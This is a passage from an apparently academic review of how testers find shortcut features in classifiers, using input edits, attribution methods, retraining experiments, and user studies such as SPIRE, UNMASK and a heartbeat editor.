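Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to distrust such inferences in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models are the sums of its values for each. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline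 to the input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, the values from such methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input, including whether it is sensitive to a spurious feature.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose its output is 3 for the input and averages 1 over the baseline inputs. Completeness then requires the feature's SHAP value to be 2. Many different functions have this output and average, and the SHAP value is 2 for all of them, whether they rise, fall or stay flat at the input. The theorem means that SHAP values alone cannot rule out the models on which SHAP fails, not that SHAP fails on every real model.

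Erasing the water and running the classifier again avoids this problem because the tester measures the response instead of inferring it. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that, once a question is concrete, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. But each run covers only one edited drawing, so a claim about drawings that nobody has edited still depends on the classifier treating them similarly.

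### Tennis rackets without people

To find out whether an effect holds across inputs, a tester can make the same edit to many of them. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did this for every common pair of objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with each object outlined by hand. Their method, SPIRE, takes the photographs that contain both objects, such as a tennis racket and a person, covers one of the objects with a grey box, and counts how often the prediction for the other changes. For a ResNet-18, covering the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63 percent of the time.

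About 2,700 pairs of objects appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. For 29 of these pairs, covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40 percent of the time. These pairs included frisbees and dogs, forks and dining tables, and ties and people. The 29 also included ties and cats, which rarely appear together, so here a cat counts as evidence that there is no tie.

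SPIRE doesn't compare the grey box with a box of the same size elsewhere in the photograph, so some of the changes in prediction may come from the boxes themselves. Plumb and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy on unedited photographs, where it recognised 86.6 percent of the rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2 percent in photographs without them. Grey boxes can't explain this gap, but photographs without people may differ in other ways, for example by showing the racket from closer up. Since such differences can't explain the changes after editing, the two comparisons together make a strong case that the model relies on people to recognise rackets.

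If nearly all of the 63 percent were rackets that the model no longer recognised, then it recognised only about 24 percent of rackets once the people were covered, well below the 41.2 percent for real photographs without people. The boxes may therefore have somewhat exaggerated how much the absence of people affects recognition.

In the unedited photographs without a racket, the presence of people raised the rate of false detections by only 0.5 percentage points. The model therefore rarely reports a racket just because people are present, although their presence helps it recognise a real one. Adding people to photographs of empty rooms would therefore have revealed little.

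### Checking text patterns on counter-examples first

Editing thousands of inputs well takes a lot of work, especially for text, where a program can't just cover a pattern with a box. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore narrows down the candidates before editing anything. It tests BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

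GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It wrote each one as a line of code that could check every sentence pair for the pattern. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the researchers looked for those correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. They kept the 10 that scored best on how strongly they correlated with the label, how many examples they covered, and how well they predicted the label.

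They then checked each pattern *b* on counter-examples, which are pairs that contain the pattern but don't have the label *k* that usually goes with it. The rate to examine is

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y}=k \mid b=1,\ y\neq k)$$

where *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the model's. If a model labels pairs with a negation "contradiction" when they are really neutral, and does so more often than for pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. This uses unedited examples and costs little. But it is still an observation, since pairs with negations may also be harder in other ways. All 10 patterns passed the check for both models.

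For the final test, GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still applied. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. They confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. Five of them show the range of results:

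| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | BERT's average drop, in points | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
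| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so it measures the correlation in the data. The pattern in the last row had the strongest correlation of all 10, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. This example is weak, because they had only 27 rewritten pairs for it, too few to rule out that BERT relies on the pattern. By their own calculation, a test of this size would detect an effect like the one they measured only about a third of the time. BERT's average drop for this pattern was larger than for the pattern in the row above, which passed with 78 pairs.

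RoBERTa's result for the pattern in the fourth row is more convincing. The same 78 rewrites that lowered BERT's probability hardly affected RoBERTa's (p = 0.91). Both models were trained on the same sentence pairs and had passed the check on counter-examples, so only the edits revealed the difference.

Some of the measured drops may come from rewrites that changed an example's meaning. A person who checked 50 of the MNLI rewrites found that 5 had drifted from the original label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely", though a more lenient reading would accept all 50. If a tenth of the rewrites drift and each lowers the probability by 60 points, the average falls by 6 points even if the model uses no shortcut. That is nearly as much as some of the confirmed drops. But real changes of meaning should have affected RoBERTa too, so drift is unlikely to explain BERT's drop for the fourth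 pattern. It could explain more for patterns where both models responded. Comparing each rewrite with a second one that puts the pattern back, as in RATE, would help to separate the effect of drift from that of the pattern.

A sentence pair often contains several patterns, and GPT-4o removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava warn that each drop is an upper limit on the pattern's own contribution. Three of the six patterns confirmed for both models measure the overlap between the sentences in slightly different ways, so they are closer to one finding than to three.

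For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the candidate patterns were words like "terrible" and "superb", and the method confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because such words express the sentiment being labelled. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words. A rewrite that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it probably contains another negative word that has the same effect on BERT's prediction.

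### Forty drawings and a control stroke

A tester with a few dozen drawings can do a similar test by hand. Suppose the tester takes 40 sailboat drawings, erases the water from each one, and separately erases a control stroke of about the same length. The table shows how many labels change:

| | Erasing the control changes the label | Erasing the control doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Erasing the water changes the label** | 2 | 10 |
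| **Erasing the water doesn't change it** | 1 | 27 |

Erasing the water changes 12 labels, or 30 percent, and erasing the control changes 3, or 7.5 percent. The same drawings appear in both counts, so the tester needs a test for paired results, such as McNemar's. It ignores the 29 drawings in which both edits had the same result, because they don't favour either stroke. In the other 11, only one of the edits changed the label, and it was the water in 10 of them. If the two strokes mattered equally, each of these drawings would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, is

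$$p = 2\cdot\frac{\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}}{2^{11}} = \frac{24}{2048} \approx 0.012$$

This is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If the tester suspected the water from the start, the result is good evidence that erasing the water has a larger effect than erasing an unrelated stroke.

The evidence is much weaker if the tester tried 20 features and reports only the one with the best result. With 20 independent features that have no effect, the chance that at least one gets a p-value of 0.012 or lower is as high as 21 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so 0.012 doesn't pass. The tester can then test only the water on new drawings, with the original threshold of 0.05. The tester could also use a larger sample from the start. With 80 drawings and the same proportions, the split would be 20 to 2 and the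 p-value about 0.0001, which passes even after the correction.

The same caution applies to automated searches. In SPIRE, a pair of objects with only 25 photographs and a true rate of 30 percent will still reach the 40 percent mark about one time in five. UNMASK addresses this by rechecking each correlation on separate data and using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

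The 40 drawings should also be a fair sample of those the classifier will receive. If the tester chose drawings with faint hulls, the result applies only to such drawings. If a few players drew most of the 40, the drawings aren't independent and the p-value is too low.

### Whether the feature is incidental

Even a tiny p-value doesn't show that water is incidental to the label, since erasing the hull could produce the same numbers. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, make this explicit by defining features in terms of correct labels. A feature is relevant to a task if there is at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and have different correct labels. It is irrelevant if there is no such pair. An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for some pair of inputs *x* and *x′* that differ only in that feature, the raw score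 for the label *t* changes by more than a chosen threshold:

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

Running the classifier provides the two scores, but the correct labels have to come from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues use a second AI model, which accepts both images and text, to identify what has changed in a picture and judge whether it is relevant. This makes the judgement faster, but the second model can get it wrong. In one of their examples, changes to the eyebrows or the sunlight made a classifier less confident about whether a person was wearing glasses, and sometimes made it give the wrong answer. It is easy to agree that these features are irrelevant, but other cases are harder.

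In Ravuru and Srivastava's results for toxic online comments, removing words for religions lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67. The method treats both as spurious patterns. But mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic, whereas insults are much of what people mean by a toxic comment, so the larger effect is less worrying. A developer could still object to the classifier's use of insults if it also flags people who quote an insult to complain about it.

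Chen and colleagues' definition needs only one pair of inputs, so it can't replace a test across many drawings. It also doesn't mention the training data. A feature counts as spurious if it is irrelevant and the model responds to it, whatever the reason.

### Where the reliance came from

To call the reliance a shortcut, a tester also has to trace it to the training data. Counting the training examples can show that the correlation was there, but several of these experiments show that a correlation in the data doesn't always make a classifier rely on it. The bar classifier ignored colour even though 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red. Goyal and colleagues had to pick the two kinds of room that were hardest to tell apart in photographs, because with easier pairs the classifiers ignored the pasted object. Plumb and colleagues created training sets with correlations of different strengths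 for 13 pairs of objects. For 5 of the pairs, even a very strong correlation did little or no harm to accuracy on balanced data.

Reliance can also appear without a matching correlation. Plumb and colleagues measured how much more common one object is in photographs that contain the other:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{P(S\mid M)-P(S)}{P(S)}$$

Here *M* is the object that the model should recognise and *S* is the one that SPIRE covers. The bias is 0.83 for tennis rackets and people, so people are 83 percent more common in photographs with rackets than in the collection as a whole. It is −0.01 for toothbrushes and people and 0.00 for birds and sheep, yet both pairs are among the 29 that SPIRE found. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn such a pattern. A simple count may also miss a more complicated correlation, since people may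 be no more common in photographs with toothbrushes, but people holding something to their mouths probably are. Another possibility is that the grey box over the person hid what made the toothbrush recognisable.

The best evidence that a correlation caused the reliance comes from retraining the model on different data. Penzel and Denzler did this with skin photographs, where coloured patches often appear next to harmless moles. They trained some networks on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches and others on data without patches, then gradually blended patches into photographs of melanomas. ResNet-18's score was 0.0053 when trained on the data with patches and 0.0006 when trained on the data without them. All the networks had started from the same kind of ImageNet training, so the patches in the training photographs are the most likely cause of the difference.

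Results for a vision transformer were less clear. Its score was 0.0013 with the original ImageNet weights, 0.0021 after training on the biased data, and 0.0002 after training on the unbiased data. Penzel and Denzler suggest that colour is useful for recognising everyday objects, and that networks learn to ignore the patches when they train on skin photographs without them. Some of a classifier's reliance on a feature may therefore be left over from earlier training on other data.

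Plumb and colleagues erased and added objects in the training photographs themselves. They removed one object or the other from some of the photographs when the two appeared together too often, and added the missing one when the two appeared together too rarely. They created equal numbers of edited photographs with and without the object the model should recognise, so that the model couldn't learn to use the traces of editing as a new shortcut. They then retrained the model's last layer.

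For the patterns SPIRE found in COCO, this raised average precision on balanced data only a little, from 46.2 to 47.3 percent. The effect was much larger for a classifier that had to tell runways from streets. When the researchers covered the airplanes, its prediction changed for half of the runways. After they removed airplanes from the training photographs that had them and added airplanes to the others, average precision on balanced data rose from 48.9 to 83.2 percent. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on airplanes because they were correlated with runways.

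For the sailboat classifier, the equivalent is to train a second network on drawings in which water is equally common under sailboats and tents, then test both networks on the same edited drawings. If the water's effect disappears in the second network, the correlation between water and sailboats in the original training drawings was probably responsible. Starting weights can also change what a network learns, so it is safer to train several networks on each set of drawings. Someone who can only send drawings to a finished classifier can't make this comparison, so they can establish that it relies on the water but not how it came to do so.

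## Whether people find shortcuts by editing inputs

The edits described so far can confirm a shortcut that a tester already suspects. For example, a tester who suspects that a classifier relies on water to recognize sailboats can erase the water from a sailboat drawing. Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, because the tester first has to think of the right feature to edit.

A tester who has no idea what the shortcut might be can still erase each stroke of a sketch in turn, which takes only seven edits for a drawing of seven strokes. But this misses redundant features and anything that isn't a stroke, such as the size of the drawing. If the boats in the training data were usually smaller than the tents, a classifier could use size, and the tester would have to think of enlarging a boat to find out.

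To measure how often people find shortcuts by editing inputs, a researcher could plant a shortcut in a classifier, give some participants an input editor and others a different tool, and count how many in each group find it. None of the studies below does all of this, but several do part of it.

### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, comparing people who knew about possible spurious signals with people who did not. The participants could not edit the images.

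The researchers first trained models to rely on one of three signals: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They added the signal to the training images of a single class. To check that a model relied on it, they used an add edit. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to class *j*, the class linked with the signal. They then added the signal *f* and calculated how often the model's label *ŷ* changed to *j*:

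$$SC_{f,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_{+f}) = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as relying on the signal if this score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. They tested three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which produces saliency maps; TCAV, which scores concepts chosen in advance; and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

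| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants using TCAV gave a shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who did not know about the signal. The table suggests a slightly less negative conclusion, because uninformed participants using SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one. They may have noticed something odd without being sure enough to reject the model. The median rating with influence functions was 3 in every condition, so this method did not help people tell the models apart.

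The study doesn't show how these people would have done with an editor, but the researchers' own add edit shows that an edit can detect a shortcut that a saliency map misses. By blurring the background, they identified models that relied on the blur, which the saliency methods were poor at revealing even when the signal was known. However, the researchers knew to try this edit because they had planted the blur themselves, and an uninformed participant would have had to think of it.

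### Shortcuts behind correct predictions

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine learning practitioners to find the problems in a classifier for ten species of bird. The researchers had planted several shortcuts. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. Some test photographs of the woodpecker lacked the cactus, so this shortcut caused visible errors. Another shortcut linked water with hooded mergansers in both the training and the test photographs, so the classifier identified these birds correctly by relying on the water.

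Participants could see which pixels mattered for each prediction, read lists of the features the classifier used, and look up which species it confused. They could not edit the photographs, because the researchers thought this would be too complex to set up. Instead, participants could search for existing photographs with or without a feature, such as a cactus.

About two-thirds of the participants found problems, but they tended to start from the classifier's errors. They didn't think to look for shortcuts behind correct predictions until the researchers nudged them, although some found one by accident while investigating an error. Only half used the search. The study had no comparison group without these tools, so it doesn't show how much the tools helped.

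After seeing a few images, one participant decided that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at other species to confirm this, but didn't work out which colours caused trouble or search for other problems. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Other participants formed a wrong idea from very few images and never checked it.

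### Physicians with a heartbeat editor

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, gave 11 physicians and 3 medical students a tool for editing the inputs to a CNN. The CNN labels a recording of one heartbeat as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. It was right 98.3 percent of the time, but 89.3 percent of the beats were normal, and it recognised only about 70 percent of the beats in each of the two rarest classes.

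Each participant used three interfaces. The baseline showed the predicted label, its probability and the parts of the beat that LIME had marked as important. Another showed the 50 training beats that the network treated as most similar, called neighbours, and used their most common label as the prediction. A third showed the neighbours and added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a beat and see how the neighbours changed.

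With each interface, participants judged 12 beats, 4 of which had a wrong label. They agreed with the model at these rates:

| Model's label | LIME | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Showing people the neighbours made them less likely to accept a wrong label, but adding the editor brought no further improvement. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and everyone used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. The rates also measure whether people accepted individual labels, not whether they found a shortcut, and the researchers had not planted one for them to find.

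Ten participants' comments show that they used the editor to test ideas about the model. One suspected that the model had labelled a beat "ventricular ectopic" (an irregular beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart) because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the model classify it as normal. After the edit, the neighbours shifted towards normal, and the participant became more confident in the original label.

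This successful prediction is weak support for the label. Another participant said that the main spike of a ventricular ectopic beat should be broad. If so, a model that treats narrowness as a sign of such beats is using the wrong rule, and the edit should have made the participant less confident. Other edits may have had the same effect as stretching. Several participants found that edits they expected to produce an irregular beat moved the neighbours towards normal instead, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the small number of irregular beats in the training data. Compressing the same beat would have been a useful control. If that had also moved the neighbours towards normal, narrowness would not explain the result.

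Participants rarely used the editor when the neighbours all looked alike and had the same label, because they saw no need to check. A shortcut could easily go unnoticed in such cases, just as the practitioners overlooked shortcuts behind correct predictions. Other participants had doubts but could not think of anything to test, especially the medical students, who often felt they didn't know enough.

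Suresh and colleagues also built a prototype for Quick, Draw! sketches, which they did not test with users. When they erased the inner rings from a drawing of an onion, almost all of its neighbours were then blueberries. They conclude that the model had learned a correlation between inner circles and onions. This doesn't suggest a shortcut, because a sliced onion does have rings.

### Six menus and 64 birds

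In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 participants with varying knowledge of machine learning and birds tried 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Some were static, while others had a slider that hid less important information, or labels that appeared when the participant pointed at part of the bird. Three let the participant edit the bird.

The editable versions had a menu for each of six parts of the bird. Each menu offered the original appearance and one alternative, such as a red wing or a blue one, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible birds. After an edit, the explanation and the predicted species changed if the mock-up was designed to change them. Participants had about two minutes to explore each version before answering questions about which parts of the bird mattered most and least.

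The 24 participants each used three editable versions, for a total of 72 trials. In 61 trials, the participant changed one part at a time and restored it before changing the next, which is good practice because it keeps the effects of the edits separate. Even so, 12 participants found the editable versions overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change.

Twenty participants found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Some also used it to clear up confusion about an explanation. For example, one participant changed the colour of a part to find out why some labels in a bar chart were crossed out. But participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the editable versions and the others.

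That result doesn't show whether editing helps people find shortcuts. The researchers had prepared the mock-ups to control what people saw, so there was no hidden rule in a real model for participants to discover. Self-ratings can't show this either, because someone who has misunderstood a model may still feel sure they understand it. A study of 24 people could also easily miss a moderate difference.

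Panigrahi and colleagues suggest limiting users to one edit at a time. This would make each result easier to interpret, but it would hide redundant features. An interface could start with single edits and then offer to combine two of them. Six parts make only 15 pairs, far fewer than the 64 possible birds.

### Makeup and smiles

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) show what people can find with an editing tool they know well. The tool uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces, to mix features from other faces into a photograph. The researchers applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on celebrity photographs to tell smiling faces from others.

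Four kinds of heat map mostly highlighted the area around the mouth, where a person would look. Editing one face, however, showed that other features also affected the classification. The classifier's prediction for the original image was very uncertain. When the researchers gave the face darker skin and hair, the classifier labelled it "not smiling" with high confidence. When they added makeup, it labelled the face "smiling" with high confidence, although the expression had hardly changed. Kirchler and colleagues suspect that the makeup effect comes from the training photographs, since female celebrities at public events are more likely both to wear makeup and to smile. The heat maps did not reveal this problem, just as they had not revealed the cat-and-dog model's reliance on colour.

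The effects varied between faces. Makeup had the opposite effect on one of the other faces, and two faces kept their "smiling" label with darker skin. Someone who had edited only the first face might have wrongly concluded that the effects were general. The edit that darkened the skin also slightly enlarged the eyes, which may have contributed to the change in label.

The researchers also tried an automatic method, which moves a face in a direction that a program has learned to associate with makeup. It changed the face's shape and expression as well. An advantage of interactive editing is that a person can notice such side effects and try again.

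This study had no participants; the researchers chose which features to test, including skin tone, makeup and hair, and did the editing themselves. Like the browser tool that painted out masts and the demonstration with watermarked cats, it shows that editing can expose a likely shortcut, but not how often other users would think of the right edit. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist even when people can test their ideas.

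### Classrooms and museums

*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) turns adding features into a classroom game for pupils aged 10 to 15. The teacher picks a label, such as "doctor" or "astronaut", and the pupils stand in front of a camera and try to make an image classifier assign it to them with high confidence. They can put on clothes, hold up objects or change the background. A shared screen shows the most successful images, so pupils can borrow each other's ideas. They can also open a heat map and browse the training images.

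In one example, the classifier confidently labelled an empty drinking glass "astronaut", possibly because the astronauts in the training images all had round glass visors. To test this, a pupil could hold up a round object that isn't made of glass, then a glass object that isn't round. But the game rewards whatever produces the highest score, so a pupil can win without running these tests or finding out which property of the drinking glass mattered.

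The shared screen may help reveal unsuspected shortcuts, since 20 pupils will probably try more objects than one pupil would. But Hilke and colleagues describe their paper as non-empirical. They explain what pupils are meant to learn, such as that a confident prediction can be wrong, and leave evaluating whether pupils learn it for later.

*Sketch, Predict, Reflect*, a conference poster from April 2026, describes two prototypes of an exhibit for a children's museum. A child draws a cat or a dog, and an AI model classifies the drawing, shows how confident it is and highlights the pixels that mattered. The child could easily go on to add a feature, such as long whiskers on a dog, and check whether the model now classifies it as a cat. The poster's abstract mentions preliminary insights from children at pop-up exhibits but doesn't describe them, so for now it offers an idea for teaching but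 no evidence that children learn from the exhibit.

### Stopping at the first confirming edit

An editor makes it easy to test an idea, but also easy to stop as soon as a result supports it. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until an explanation fits what they already believed. They raise this as a risk and did not measure it, but a short calculation shows how serious it could be. Suppose erasing an irrelevant stroke changes the label in 7.5 percent of drawings, as in the invented test of 40 sailboats. A tester who wrongly believes that the stroke matters tries one drawing after another and stops at the first changed label. The chance of finding one within ten drawings is

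$$1-(1-0.075)^{10} \approx 0.54$$

More than half of such testers would therefore find an example that seems to prove them right. A tester who remembers only the last drawing will think the edit worked, even if it failed nine times before.

An interface could counter this by logging every edit, including those that changed nothing. The heartbeat editor keeps a simple log by adding a new row below the original beat for each edit. But the study did not compare editors with and without these rows, so it doesn't show whether the rows made people more careful. Panigrahi and colleagues call for research on tools that keep a history of the user's actions.

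Showing scores as well as labels would help people notice small effects, but people also need to know how to interpret the scores. The physicians who used the LIME interface saw a probability for each prediction, and many had trouble interpreting it. The change in score after an edit may be easier to interpret than a single probability, though none of these studies tested this.

After the user erases the water, a program could also erase a different stroke of similar length as a control and show both results side by side. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the classifier relies on water or that it reacts to any missing stroke. Suppose also that in the first case, erasing the water lowers the score in 90 percent of drawings and erasing a cloud lowers it in 10 percent, while in the second, either edit lowers it in 60 percent.

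If the score drops when the tester erases the water from one drawing, the probability that the classifier relies on water rises from 50 to only 60 percent. If the tester erases the water from a second drawing and the score drops again, the probability rises to 69 percent. If the tester instead erases a cloud and the score stays the same, it rises to 77 percent, so in this example the control edit gives stronger evidence than a second confirming edit. Six participants in the heartbeat study tried several small edits to see how stable a prediction was, but the editor did not suggest any controls, so the study doesn't show whether suggesting them would help.

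After an erase edit, the program could also prompt the user to add the same feature to a drawing from another class, for example by offering to copy the erased water under a tent. This would be most useful when erasing the water hasn't changed the label, because the classifier may still use the water even if the rest of the drawing is enough for that label. None of these studies tested such a prompt. The closest evidence is that the bird practitioners considered shortcuts behind correct predictions after researchers nudged them. But those researchers knew where the shortcuts were, and an interface would have to prompt users without that information.

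For users who cannot think of anything to test, Suresh and colleagues propose having a program search for small changes to the input that greatly affect the output. The user could then investigate the meaningful ones. This would help users discover shortcuts, but it might steer them towards edits that change the output only because they make the input strange. The program should therefore show each suggestion with a control, and include some edits that had no effect.
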